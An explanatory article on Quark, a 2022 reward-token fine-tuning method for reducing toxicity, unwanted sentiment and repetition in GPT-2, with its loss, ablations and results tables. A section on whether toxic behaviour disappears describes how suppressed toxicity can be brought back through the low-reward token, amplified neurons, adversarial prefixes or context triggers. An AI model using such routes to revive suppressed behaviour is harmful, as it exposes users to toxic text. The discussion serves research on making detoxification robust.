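# Quark: training language models on reward labels to reduce toxicity, unwanted sentiment and repetition

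## The problem Quark addressed and the ideas it combined

Quark, short for Quantized Reward Konditioning, is a method for fine-tuning a language model so that its output scores better on some automatic measure. Lu, Welleck and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington introduced it in a 2022 NeurIPS paper. In their experiments with GPT-2, Quark reduced toxicity and unwanted sentiment more than the standard reinforcement-learning method of the time. It reduced repetition most when they combined it with an older training loss.

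In Quark, the model writes completions for many prompts, a program scores them, and the completions are grouped by rank. Each group has its own reward token, and the model trains on the completions with their group's token placed before the prompt. Users of the trained model put the top group's token before their prompts.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of fitting language models to people's wishes, has two parts. People compare outputs, and a reward function learns from their choices to give any text a single score. Then an optimiser, in 2022 commonly Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model until its texts score higher. Quark replaces only the optimiser. The 2022 experiments used no human comparisons in training GPT-2. The scores came from Perspective API, Google's toxicity-scoring service, from a sentiment classifier, and from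 a formula that counts repeated phrases. Human raters judged the results afterwards, and Lu and colleagues list rewards related to human preferences as future work. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) also began without human comparisons, running their optimiser on the score of a classifier of Amazon reviews before they turned to a reward function fitted to human choices.

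In the paper's subtitle, "unlearning" means making an unwanted behaviour rarer. Later work more often uses the word for making a model lose particular training data or knowledge, such as one person's records, and judges success by whether anyone can still get the material out. Quark does not attempt this. Lu and colleagues compare their aim to model editing, "but for rewards rather than datapoints". A model trained with Quark keeps a reward token for its worst group, and it writes more toxic text with that token before the prompt than with the top one. Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the low-ranking tokens' parameters before a public release. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) had already used the word in the behavioural sense, writing in *RealToxicityPrompts* that models need to "unlearn" toxicity, and Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) later did the same in *Pretraining Language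 Models with Human Preferences*.

### What GPT-2 picked up from the web

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text, whether or not that text is worth imitating. GPT-2 was trained on WebText, which *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues) describes as millions of web pages. OpenAI gathered these pages by following links that Reddit users had posted.

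Gehman and colleagues scored this collection with Perspective API. About 4.3% of the documents received a score of 0.5 or more, their threshold for calling a text toxic, although OpenAI had used a blocklist to exclude offensive Reddit forums. At least 40,000 of the documents had also been shared on a forum that Reddit later quarantined.

A few per cent is enough for a model to produce toxic text. The same researchers took 100,000 sentences from the web, cut each in half, and had GPT-2 continue the first halves. For 48% of the non-toxic prompts, at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. This is a strict measure, since one toxic continuation in 25 counts against the model, but a product with many users generates far more than 25 texts. Some of the prompts that led every tested model to produce toxic text looked harmless and ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of".

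Unwanted tone is a milder problem. GPT-2 tends to continue in the tone of its prompt, as good prediction requires, but this is a drawback for someone building a cheerful chatbot. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) assembled one set of prompts that GPT-2 overwhelmingly continued in a negative tone and another that it overwhelmingly continued in a positive one. A sentiment classifier rated 0% of the continuations positive in the first set and 99% in the second. Because the prompts were selected for this behavior, these percentages are little guide to average web text, but the prompts are a demanding test for any method meant to reverse the tone.

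Repetition has a different origin, because the model's training text contains little of it. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) generated text from the larger GPT-2 models with beam search, which looks for a text that is highly probable as a whole. The output fell into loops; in one example, the name of a Mexican university recurs until the text breaks off. They also measured the probability the model gave to a repeated phrase and found that it rose with each repetition.

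Welleck (also an author of Quark), Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, attribute repetition to the training objective. With greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, 43% of the short word sequences in their model's continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. They argue that ordinary training fits the whole probability distribution and puts little emphasis on which token ranks first. It also corrects the model's next-token predictions only after human-written text, never after the model's own, so small errors accumulate when the model generates text. Sampling at random from the probable tokens removes much of the repetition from the output but doesn't correct the underlying probabilities. The cause is still disputed. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation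 between repetitive output and repetition in the training data, and they argue that earlier remedies, including unlikelihood training, worked because they all penalise repetition in that data.

### The detector problem

Toxicity, unwanted sentiment and repetition are fairly easy to detect by machine once the text is complete. It is harder to turn the detector's score into a correction. Ordinary training has a target at every position, a token that should have been more probable. A toxicity score covers the whole completion and does not identify which token should have been different. A prompt from Liu and colleagues, "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", shows how hard it can be to find that token. The next word might be "his" or "her". Both words are common, but the choice between them determines whether the sentence describes an assault.

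The goal is to raise the average reward E[r(x, y)], taken over prompts x and completions y sampled from the model. The model's parameters affect the reward only by changing which completions it samples. Sampling a token is a discrete choice and cannot be differentiated, so backpropagation, the usual way to compute how each parameter should change, does not work through the sampling step. Perspective API adds a further barrier because the detector is a remote service that returns scores without exposing its internals.

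Reinforcement learning is designed for signals of this kind, but it had a reputation for being troublesome. By 2022, researchers had tried two ways to avoid it.

One earlier method was to train the model further on clean text. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's training on about 150,000 web documents with very low toxicity scores. The share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%, and for toxic prompts it fell from 88% to 59%. They wondered whether a model can ever fully forget toxic training text this way. Citing earlier work, Lu and colleagues add that text with exactly the wanted qualities is hard or impossible to collect, and that a model may overfit to the new text and lose general abilities. Toxicity detectors also overrate the toxicity of African American English, so using one to select the training text may exclude text by Black authors.

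The other way leaves the model's parameters alone and steers it at decoding time, while it writes.

- PPLM, from *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), uses the gradients of an attribute classifier to adjust the model's internal states at every step.
- GeDi, from Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, runs a smaller language model twice, once under a label for the wanted attribute and once under a label for its opposite, and uses Bayes' rule to favour tokens that point to the wanted one.
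- DExperts adds to the model's raw token scores z the difference between two helper models, giving z + α(z⁺ − z⁻), where one helper has trained on desirable text, the other on undesirable text, and α sets the strength.

These methods reduced toxicity by very different amounts. In Liu and colleagues' tests, DExperts lowered toxicity probability (the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion in 25) from 0.520 to 0.128 and GeDi lowered it to 0.217, while PPLM barely lowered it. Gehman and colleagues had found PPLM among the best, but they sampled only ten completions per prompt from it, so a toxic one had fewer chances to appear.

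The objections to PPLM, GeDi and DExperts were that they needed extra computation to generate text and seemed to make it less fluent. PPLM took 14 seconds per output, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2. GeDi is far quicker, but both it and DExperts still need helper models running beside the main one for every token. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a larger model predicts the text, rose from 25 for plain GPT-2 to 32 with DExperts and 60 with GeDi. Human raters nevertheless judged DExperts as fluent as GPT-2, so the case against DExperts in 2022 was weaker than the perplexity figures suggest, and rested more on the extra computation its helper models needed.

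### PPO and the pull towards the original model

Lu and colleagues went back to reinforcement learning and rebuilt it from parts of three earlier systems. From PPO, as Ziegler and colleagues had applied it to a GPT-2 of 774 million parameters, they took the idea of tying the model to its starting point. A model that chases a sentiment score with no restraint ends up writing incoherent text that happens to please the classifier. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

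R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ pθ(y|x) / p0(y|x) ]

Here p0 is the original model, pθ is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If pθ gives a completion a higher probability than p0 does, the logarithm is positive and the reward shrinks. The penalty is called a KL penalty because the average of the logarithm over pθ's own samples is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

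Quark also drops PPO's value network, which learns to predict the reward to expect for a prompt. The prediction is useful because a reward of 0.7 is poor for a prompt where the model usually gets 0.9 but excellent for one where it usually gets 0.2. PPO strengthens the tokens of a completion according to how far the actual reward exceeded the prediction. This steadies the training, but Lu and colleagues point out that such additional models often double the number of parameters to train. PPO also limits the size of each update and may adjust β during training, and these settings need tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which proposed another alternative, likewise called RLHF complex and often unstable.

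Quark still keeps the trained model close to the original, but it does this through the training loss instead of the reward. The loss compares the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each token, rather than relying on the one sampled text. Instead of using a value network, Quark ranks all the stored completions by reward and divides them into groups, and only a completion's group matters. This is simpler but cruder in one respect. Because the ranking covers all prompts together, a decent completion of a nasty prompt is ranked against completions of easy ones, a difference that a value network can allow for.

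### Conditioning on reward and labelling with tokens

Quark takes the idea of telling the model in advance how good the result should be from *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021). They worked on games and simulated robots in the offline setting, where the model learns from a fixed record of past play and cannot try new actions. They wrote each episode as a sequence of triples, each containing the total reward still to come, the current state and the action taken. They then trained a Transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-2, to predict each action from what preceded it. To use the model, one sets a high target for the total reward, lets the model act, subtracts the reward it has just earned from the target, and repeats.

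Their simplest example is a search for the shortest path through a graph, with a reward of −1 for each step short of the goal. The training data contained only random walks. When conditioned on the highest achievable total reward, the model still produced optimal paths, because some stretches of the random walks were efficient and the stated totals identified them. The procedure uses no value function. On larger benchmarks it mostly performed comparably to specialised offline methods, with exceptions such as the Atari game Qbert, where it scored 15 against 104 for the strongest rival. The approach is still in use. *Decision Titan* (2026) builds on it and describes it as appealing because it avoids many of the instabilities of value estimation.

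Quark likewise puts the desired reward before the output. It treats a whole completion as one action with one score, so there is no running total to update. The larger change is that Quark adds to its data during training. The model keeps writing new completions conditioned on the top reward token, and these join the data pool, so the top group can eventually hold better text than the original GPT-2 supplied.

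Quark takes the form of its label from CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model that Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained from scratch at Salesforce. Every training text began with a control code for its source, such as Wikipedia, a Reddit forum or a web address, and product reviews could also carry their star rating. The model learned p(x|c), the probability of text x given code c. Given the opening "A knife", it writes about a stabbing under the code for horror stories and about a satisfied customer under the code for reviews. Quark's reward tokens work mechanically like these codes. They are new vocabulary entries, each with a learned vector, placed at the front of the input.

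CTRL's codes gave a text's source rather than a grade, however, and Krause and colleagues thought CTRL of limited use for controlling what a model should *not* write. Gehman and colleagues had tried labelling text by toxicity instead. They trained GPT-2 further on web documents, some of which carried a token for toxic or non-toxic, and then generated text with the non-toxic token in front. Toxicity probability on harmless prompts fell only from 0.48 to 0.44. Quark uses a similar method, but Gehman and colleagues assigned their two labels once, to documents that other people had written. In Quark's toxicity experiment, Lu and colleagues sorted the model's own completions into five grades, and sorted the pool again each time new completions came in.

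## The training loop, step by step

Quark starts with two copies of GPT-2. One copy, p0, stays frozen. Training changes the other, pθ, whose vocabulary also gains the K reward tokens r1 to rK. For the toxicity experiment, Lu and colleagues used GPT-2 large and 85,000 of Gehman and colleagues' prompts. The model writes a completion for each prompt, and Perspective API gives it a reward from 0 (toxic) to 1 (harmless). Each prompt goes into the data pool with its completion and reward. The pool can also start from existing text, such as a supervised dataset.

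Quark then repeats three steps: sorting the pool, training the model on it, and adding new completions. Training to reduce toxicity took 8,000 updates of 128 examples each, with 16 rounds of new completions, or one every 500 updates. The whole run took about 100 GPU hours on four GPUs, or roughly a day if all four ran throughout.

### Sorting the pool

Quark sorts the whole pool by reward and divides it into K quantiles of equal size. For toxicity, K = 5, so r5 labels the fifth with the highest rewards and r1 the fifth with the lowest. The labels depend only on the order of the rewards, so squaring every reward would not change them, and the reward's scale doesn't need tuning.

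Suppose the pool holds five completions each of two prompts. Prompt A is harmless, and its completions score 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90. Prompt B invites abuse, and its completions score 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. Sorting all ten together into five quantiles puts two completions in each. The table compares this with sorting each prompt's completions separately.

| | r5 | r4 | r3 | r2 | r1 |
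|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled sorting, prompt A | 0.99, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.90 | none | none |
| Pooled sorting, prompt B | none | none | 0.80 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.10 |
| Sorting within each prompt, A | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Sorting within each prompt, B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With pooled sorting, the model never sees r5 in front of prompt B during training, yet users put r5 in front of every prompt. The model has to generalise from the r5 completions of other prompts and from how B's own completions change between r1 and r3, extending that change two grades beyond any example of B. New completions of B help only if they score high enough. One that scores 0.85 would still rank below all of A's.

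Sorting within each prompt closes this gap, since B's 0.80 then gets r5. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, found this crucial when they applied Quark to summarisation. However, the tokens no longer stand for a fixed standard, because A's better score of 0.90 now gets r1. Sorting this way also requires several completions per prompt from the start, whereas Quark's published algorithm draws one per prompt in each round.

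The number of quantiles, K, sets how selective the top token is. When Lu and colleagues raised K, toxicity fell, because a smaller top group has a higher average reward. The text also became slightly less fluent as the model moved further from GPT-2.

### The loss

Training then maximises

E_{k∼U(1,K)} E_{(x,y)∼D^k} [ log pθ(y | x, r_k) − β Σ_t KL( p0(· | y_<t, x) ‖ pθ(· | y_<t, x, r_k) ) ]

- k is the number of a quantile, drawn with equal chances from 1 to K, and D^k is the set of pool entries in that quantile.
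- x is a prompt and y its completion. The symbol y_<t stands for the tokens of y before position t, and the sum runs over all positions in y.
- log pθ(y | x, r_k) is the log-probability that the model in training gives to the whole completion when r_k stands before the prompt. This is the ordinary training objective of a language model with one extra token in the input.
- KL( p0 ‖ pθ ) is the sum, over every token v in the vocabulary, of p0(v) log [ p0(v) / pθ(v) ].
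- β sets the weight of this penalty and was 0.05 for toxicity.

The original model never receives a reward token, so the penalty pulls the trained model's behaviour under all five tokens towards the same distribution.

Quark's exact sum is steadier than PPO's sampled penalty. Take a position where p0 gives "his" and "her" a probability of 0.5 each and pθ gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Quark's penalty is 0.51 every time. The sampled version is 0.59 if the model writes "his" and −1.61 if it writes "her", and only the average over many samples, 0.37, measures the distance between the models. That average is also a different quantity, KL( pθ ‖ p0 ). It grows fastest when the trained model favours tokens that the original found unlikely, whereas Quark's grows fastest when the trained model abandons tokens that the original found likely. (The short code sample in Lu and colleagues' appendix hands the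 two distributions to the PyTorch library in the opposite order, which gives KL( pθ ‖ p0 ) after all. It is still an exact sum over the vocabulary.)

The penalty made little difference to the results. On validation prompts, the full method reached an average maximum toxicity of 0.194 and a perplexity of 12.72. Without the penalty, the figures were 0.192 and 13.29. A sampled penalty like PPO's gave 0.194 and 13.86, which was worse than using no penalty. Lu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the sampled estimate. They report no error bars because they could not do enough repeated runs, so a difference of 0.002 in toxicity may be due to chance. Larger values of β lowered perplexity and slightly raised toxicity. Abadal Lloret and colleagues saw so little effect from β in their summarisation experiments that they dropped the term.

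### The top token as a learned filter

What the loss teaches is easiest to see without the penalty. Fix a prompt x and a token r_k. Let q(y | x) be the share of x's completions in the pool that read y, and let q_k(y | x) be the same share counted only within quantile k. Averaged over these completions, the first term of the loss equals

−H(q_k) − KL( q_k ‖ pθ )

The entropy H(q_k) depends only on the data, so training can improve only the second part, which is best when pθ matches q_k exactly. The ideal model is therefore

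pθ(y | x, r_k) = q_k(y | x) = q(y | x) · 1[y is in quantile k] / P(k | x)

where the bracket is 1 or 0 and P(k | x) is the share of x's completions that fall in quantile k.

In the first round, the pool contains GPT-2's own completions. Under r5, the ideal model therefore writes only what GPT-2 would write that scores above the cut-off for the top fifth, with the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. Repeatedly sampling from GPT-2 and discarding every completion below the cut-off would give the same result. Quark trains the model to produce this filtered distribution directly, so at use it needs only one sample and no detector. For prompt B in the example, P(5 | B) is zero and the formula is undefined, so whatever the model writes there comes from generalisation.

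Adding the penalty back changes the ideal model only slightly. The best next-token distribution at each position becomes a weighted average, (q_k + β p0) / (1 + β). With β = 0.05, the filtered pool gets about 95% of the weight and the original GPT-2 about 5%, which fits the small effect of removing the penalty. The GPT-2 share also sets a minimum probability for unwanted words. If GPT-2 would write an insult at some point with probability 0.10, even the ideal model under r5 would write it with probability at least about 0.005. The weighted average follows from the published loss and would not hold exactly for the reversed divergence in the code sample.

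### Exploration

Filtering can only select completions already in the pool, so the exploration step adds one new completion per prompt, which the current model generates conditioned on r5. The new completion's score determines its label, so a toxic one can still be labeled r1.

This can raise the standard quickly. Suppose the model were a perfect filter and all prompts were alike. The first pool has N completions, and r5 marks the best 20% of what GPT-2 writes. One round adds N more, all good enough for the old top fifth. The pool now has 1.2N completions above the old cut-off, but the new top fifth holds only 0.4N, so r5 now marks the best 6.7% of GPT-2's output. It marks the best 2.9% after a second round and about one completion in 6,000 after sixteen. Real training moves more slowly because the model is an imperfect filter and has only 500 updates between rounds.

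Lu and colleagues tested these choices by changing how the model explores and which quantiles it learns from. Dist-2 measures diversity as the number of distinct two-word sequences divided by the length of the text.

| Variant | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.194 | 0.035 | 12.72 | 0.79 |
| Random reward tokens in exploration | 0.286 | 0.109 | 12.40 | 0.80 |
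| Exploration with the original model | 0.291 | 0.183 | 12.53 | 0.78 |
| Training on the best quantile only | 0.115 | 0.014 | 21.92 | 0.43 |
| Training on the best quantile only, no tokens | 0.263 | 0.146 | 14.19 | 0.73 |

If the original model generates the new samples, the pool grows but its quality does not improve, so r5 still labels the best fifth of GPT-2's output. Average maximum toxicity is then 0.291 rather than 0.194. Sampling with random reward tokens works only slightly better, because much of the new text comes from the lower grades.

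Training on the best quantile alone gave the lowest toxicity of all, but it reduced fluency and cut diversity by nearly half. Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting, which is consistent with how often the examples would repeat. The first 500 updates use 64,000 examples. With the full pool of 85,000 completions, that is less than one use per completion, but the top fifth holds only 17,000, so the model would see each of them almost four times. The worse text is therefore useful in training because it supplies varied English that the model can learn from without imitating it when conditioned on r5.

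The last row is harder to interpret. Toxicity rose from 0.115 to 0.263 when the reward token was removed from a model trained only on the best quantile. Removing it should change little, because every training example has the same token, r5, which therefore carries no information. Lu and colleagues take the result as evidence that the tokens matter, but do not explain why a constant token should matter so much. Comparing models trained on all quantiles with and without tokens would not help either, since the model without tokens would imitate the good and bad text together.

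With the number of updates fixed at 8,000, exploring more often lowered toxicity and raised diversity. Perplexity first fell and then rose. Lu and colleagues suggest that it fell because a larger pool reduced overfitting, and rose because optimizing for reward began to reduce fluency. They tried between 1 and 16 rounds and chose 16, so more rounds might have lowered toxicity further.

### Does the toxic behaviour disappear?

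Because the model also trains on its worst text, prompting it with r1 still produces toxic writing. Deleting the embeddings of the low-reward tokens before release removes very little of what the model uses to produce that text. In GPT-2 large, each embedding is 1,280 numbers, while the model has 774 million parameters. The layers that learned to respond to r1 remain, and anyone with the weights could try to fit a new vector that activates them. Lu and colleagues expect deletion to make bad output rarer but concede that it "doesn't fully mitigate undesirable behavior".

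Research on a similar technique suggests that replacing r1 need not require a new vector. In inoculation prompting, researchers train a model on unwanted behaviour together with an instruction that asks for it, then omit the instruction when the model is used. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the model may learn to show the behaviour only when something in the context triggers it, though the paper also reports leakage into other contexts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) looked for prompts that bring the behaviour back. The behaviour returned more strongly when a prompt put the model in an internal state closer to the one it had during the inoculated training, and this similarity predicted the return better than similar wording did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. If it carries over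 to Quark, some ordinary prompts could have the same effect as r1 after r1 is deleted.

Lu and colleagues found that toxicity fell under all five tokens as training went on, including r1, the worst, although the order from worst to best stayed the same. This seems to be evidence against the idea that the model was merely learning to separate its behaviour by token, since such a model might be expected to stay just as toxic under r1.

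But changes in the pool would produce this fall even without any forgetting. At first, r1 labels the worst fifth of GPT-2's completions. After four perfect rounds of exploration, the pool is five times as large, so its bottom fifth holds as many completions as the whole original sample. That fifth now includes the lower 80% of GPT-2's completions and some better text. The model then writes milder text under r1 because r1 now labels milder text, so the falling curves are weak evidence that Quark erases anything.

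Better evidence comes from studies that look inside a detoxified model. Most concern Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of completions and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to GPT-2 medium with 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. They had first located vectors in the network that promote toxic words when active. DPO cut the toxicity score on a set of especially provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, but the vectors barely changed. The model had learned small adjustments elsewhere that kept them from activating. A tenfold increase in the weights that trigger just seven of these vectors brought toxicity back to 0.458 and hardly changed perplexity. The researchers conclude that the capabilities were "not removed, but rather bypassed".

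Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) corrected part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. In four models, including GPT-2 medium, they set only the most toxic neurons to the activity levels they have after DPO. This reproduced 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in the same layers, though a little under half of those shifts pushed towards toxicity. This changes the explanation of how the bypass works, but it gives no reason to think that DPO removed the capability, since the weights they compared were again almost the same before and after.

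Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO changes the weights so little because it penalises distance from the original model, as many RLHF methods do. Quark also has this penalty, but a weak one, so its weights may have moved further. Lu and colleagues have released their trained models for all three tasks, so others could check this.

Another test is how easily the behaviour returns. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) used DPO to lower GPT-2 medium's toxicity on Gehman and colleagues' prompts from 0.513 to 0.224. Toxicity rose to 0.357 after they fine-tuned the model on ten toxic examples, and an automated search for adversarial prefixes raised it to 0.660, above the untreated model's score. Their own method trains the model until a small classifier can no longer tell from its internal states whether a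 continuation is toxic. With this method, toxicity rose from 0.206 to only 0.294 after the ten examples and 0.208 under the prefix search. Quark's objective works against this kind of erasure, because the model has to represent the difference between toxic and harmless text to write each on demand.

Even perfect output under r5 would not show whether the model had lost what it learned under r1. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) took a small model that had learned English and Korean and trained it to match the outputs of one that had learned only English. Their outputs became almost indistinguishable, yet the first model relearned Korean much faster than the second learned it. A network with random initial weights, trained on the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Quark could likewise train a new network on the trained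 model's outputs under r5, so that the new network never trains on the text under r1. However, that network would have to learn English from scratch, which takes far more compute than deleting a few embeddings.

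## What the three experiments found

Lu and colleagues evaluated Quark on the text its models generated when conditioned on the top reward token. In each experiment, they compared the text's automatic scores with those of earlier methods, then asked human raters to judge samples.

### Toxicity

Lu and colleagues tested the toxicity model on 10,000 harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that they had kept out of training. The model wrote 25 completions of each, and Perspective API scored their toxicity. They also tested the model on WritingPrompts, a story-writing dataset they had not used in training. In the table, average maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 completions, averaged over prompts. DAPT is GPT-2 with further training on clean web text.

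| Model | RealToxicityPrompts: average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | WritingPrompts: average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.572 | 0.610 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.442 | 0.363 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.261 | 0.050 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.343 | 0.156 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.234 | 0.048 |
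| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.193 | 0.018 |

With Quark, about 350 of the 10,000 prompts led to at least one toxic completion, compared with 5,200 for plain GPT-2 and 440 for PPO. GPT-2 was more toxic on WritingPrompts than on the first set, but Quark was less toxic there, so it had learned more than safe answers to its training prompts. In one published example, the prompt was "The reason why the Muslims were unable to", and GPT-2 continued with an execution and a slaughter, while Quark wrote about the lack of infrastructure for a city in North Africa.

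The gap of 90 prompts between Quark and PPO is too large to come from the choice of test prompts, but without error bars, chance differences between training runs could still explain it. Lu and colleagues also built the PPO baseline themselves. They searched over the number of quantiles, the KL penalty weight and the exploration frequency for Quark, but they describe no such search for PPO, whose results also depend on its settings.

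The perplexity column makes DAPT, GeDi and DExperts look worse than they were, because Lu and colleagues copied those rows from Liu and colleagues, who gave plain GPT-2 a perplexity of 25.45, not 11.31. GPT-2's toxicity figures are the same in both papers, so the two groups probably calculated perplexity differently. Compared with GPT-2 in the same paper, DExperts raised perplexity by 27%, to 32.41, and did not nearly triple it, as a comparison with 11.31 would suggest. PPO raised perplexity by 26% and Quark by 10%, which is still the smallest increase. Quark and PPO both made the text slightly less varied, with Dist-2 falling from 0.85 to 0.80.

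For the human evaluation, Lu and colleagues drew 100 prompts from each dataset and paired Quark's completions with those of each baseline. Three crowdworkers judged which text in each pair was less rude or disrespectful, which fit the prompt better and which was more fluent. On RealToxicityPrompts, Quark's text was less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of judgments and more toxic in 7%, with no preference in the rest. Compared with DExperts' text, it was less toxic in 14% and more toxic in 10%.

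Quark tied with PPO and DAPT on RealToxicityPrompts, with raters judging Quark less toxic in 12% of pairs and the rival less toxic in another 12%, although Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than every baseline on both datasets. On WritingPrompts, raters judged Quark less toxic than PPO in 15% of pairs and more toxic in 8%. Against DAPT, the figures were 16% and 10%. Raters compared at most 200 pairs of texts for each rival and dataset, so Quark's lead over PPO on WritingPrompts was 14 pairs or fewer.

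Quark and DAPT tied in the ratings, although DAPT's toxicity probability is ten times Quark's. Toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 completions, while the raters saw completions drawn at random. If only 1.4% of DAPT's completions were toxic, each from a different prompt, 36% of prompts would have a toxic completion. Most of the rated pairs probably contained nothing toxic. The ratings therefore support the claim that Quark's ordinary output is milder than GPT-2's, but they are weak evidence about rare, severe failures.

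### Sentiment

The sentiment reward came from a public classifier, trained on film reviews, that gives a text a score from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Lu and colleagues kept the settings of the toxicity experiment and trained GPT-2 large once toward positive sentiment and once toward negative. They tested the trained models on Liu and colleagues' 2,500 negative, 2,500 positive and 5,000 neutral prompts.

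| Model | Negative prompts: % positive after steering towards positive | Positive prompts: % positive after steering towards negative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (no steering) | 0.00 | 99.08 |
| GeDi | 26.80 | 39.57 |
| DExperts | 36.42 | 35.99 |
| PPO | 43.13 | 32.22 |
| Quark | 46.55 | 27.50 |

Quark steered sentiment best in both directions, but more than half of its continuations were still negative on the negative prompts, which GPT-2 had always continued negatively. On neutral prompts the leading methods hardly differed: 95.00% of continuations were positive for Quark, 94.46% for DExperts and 94.10% for PPO.

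Steering towards negative text was easier, and 72.5% of Quark's continuations of positive prompts were negative. Liu and colleagues had seen the same asymmetry with DExperts. They suspect it is easier to derail a cheerful text than to turn a gloomy one positive.

Human ratings are more informative for sentiment than for toxicity, because almost every continuation has a tone readers can judge. In the negative-to-positive test, raters found Quark's text more positive than GPT-2's in 58% of judgments and less positive in 4%. Quark also beat PPO, by 16% to 6% when the aim was positive text and by 37% to 21% when it was negative. It beat DExperts by 32% to 18% and 37% to 29%, respectively. Raters also preferred Quark's fluency to PPO's in both directions. The human evidence for Quark over PPO is thus stronger for sentiment than for toxicity.

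### Repetition

The third experiment used GPT-2 base, a smaller model, and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million tokens. Lu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the articles in the ordinary way and then applied Quark with eight quantiles. This took 60,000 updates and about 600 GPU hours, six times as many hours as the toxicity run. During exploration, half of the new text came from greedy decoding and half from random sampling, so the pool held both repetitive and varied examples. At test time every model used greedy decoding, which produces the most repetition.

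The reward is a formula rather than a classifier:

diversity(y) = ∏ₙ₌₂⁴ (distinct n-grams in y / all n-grams in y)

An n-gram is a run of n tokens. Counting words as tokens, "the cat sat the cat sat" has five 2-grams, three of them distinct; four 3-grams, three of them distinct; and three 4-grams, all distinct. Its diversity is 3/5 × 3/4 × 3/3 = 0.45. A text that never repeats a pair of adjacent tokens scores 1.

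The main rival was unlikelihood training, the remedy that Welleck and colleagues had proposed in 2019. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss at each position t:

Lₜ = −log pθ(xₜ | x_<t) − α Σ_{c∈Cₜ} log(1 − pθ(c | x_<t))

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which trains the model to raise the probability of the correct next token xₜ. Cₜ is the set of tokens that have already appeared in the text, except xₜ, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, a token in Cₜ adds 0.01 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.01, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.9. Welleck and colleagues also devised a version for text the model generates, which penalises each token in a repeated n-gram.

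Unlikelihood training has an advantage over Quark in reducing repetition. It penalizes particular tokens, so backpropagation can lower their probabilities directly, whereas Quark's reward label gives only the rank of the whole completion. The two methods can be combined by adding the unlikelihood penalty to Quark's loss.

In the next table, MAUVE measures how closely the model's texts as a group resemble human writing, with higher values better. Unlike in the toxicity test, perplexity here measures how poorly the trained model itself predicts real Wikipedia text, so a rise means the model has become worse at predicting it.

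| Method | Diversity | MAUVE | Perplexity | Overall human rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.03 | 24.23 | 1.96 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.61 | 0.69 | 28.57 | 3.00 |
| Quark | 0.35 | 0.74 | 26.22 | 2.77 |
| Quark with unlikelihood | 0.67 | 0.82 | 27.97 | 3.87 |

Unlikelihood training alone scored higher than Quark alone on diversity, 0.61 to 0.35, and on the overall rating. Combining them gave the best results on both. The combination was only slightly more diverse than unlikelihood training alone, but the human rating rose from 3.00 to 3.87, close to the 4.07 that raters gave the real Wikipedia text. Lu and colleagues call the size of this gain surprising. Quark's text repeated itself more than the unlikelihood model's but resembled human writing slightly more closely, as measured by MAUVE. Part of the gain may have come from Quark making the text more natural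 in ways that a penalty on repeated tokens cannot.

Each rating covered 100 prompts. Agreement between raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 for overall quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The 0.87-point difference is unlikely to be rater noise, but it may depend on the particular training run, since this experiment has no error bars either. The combination predicted real text somewhat less well, with perplexity rising from 24.23 to 27.97.

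### Training and testing on the same score

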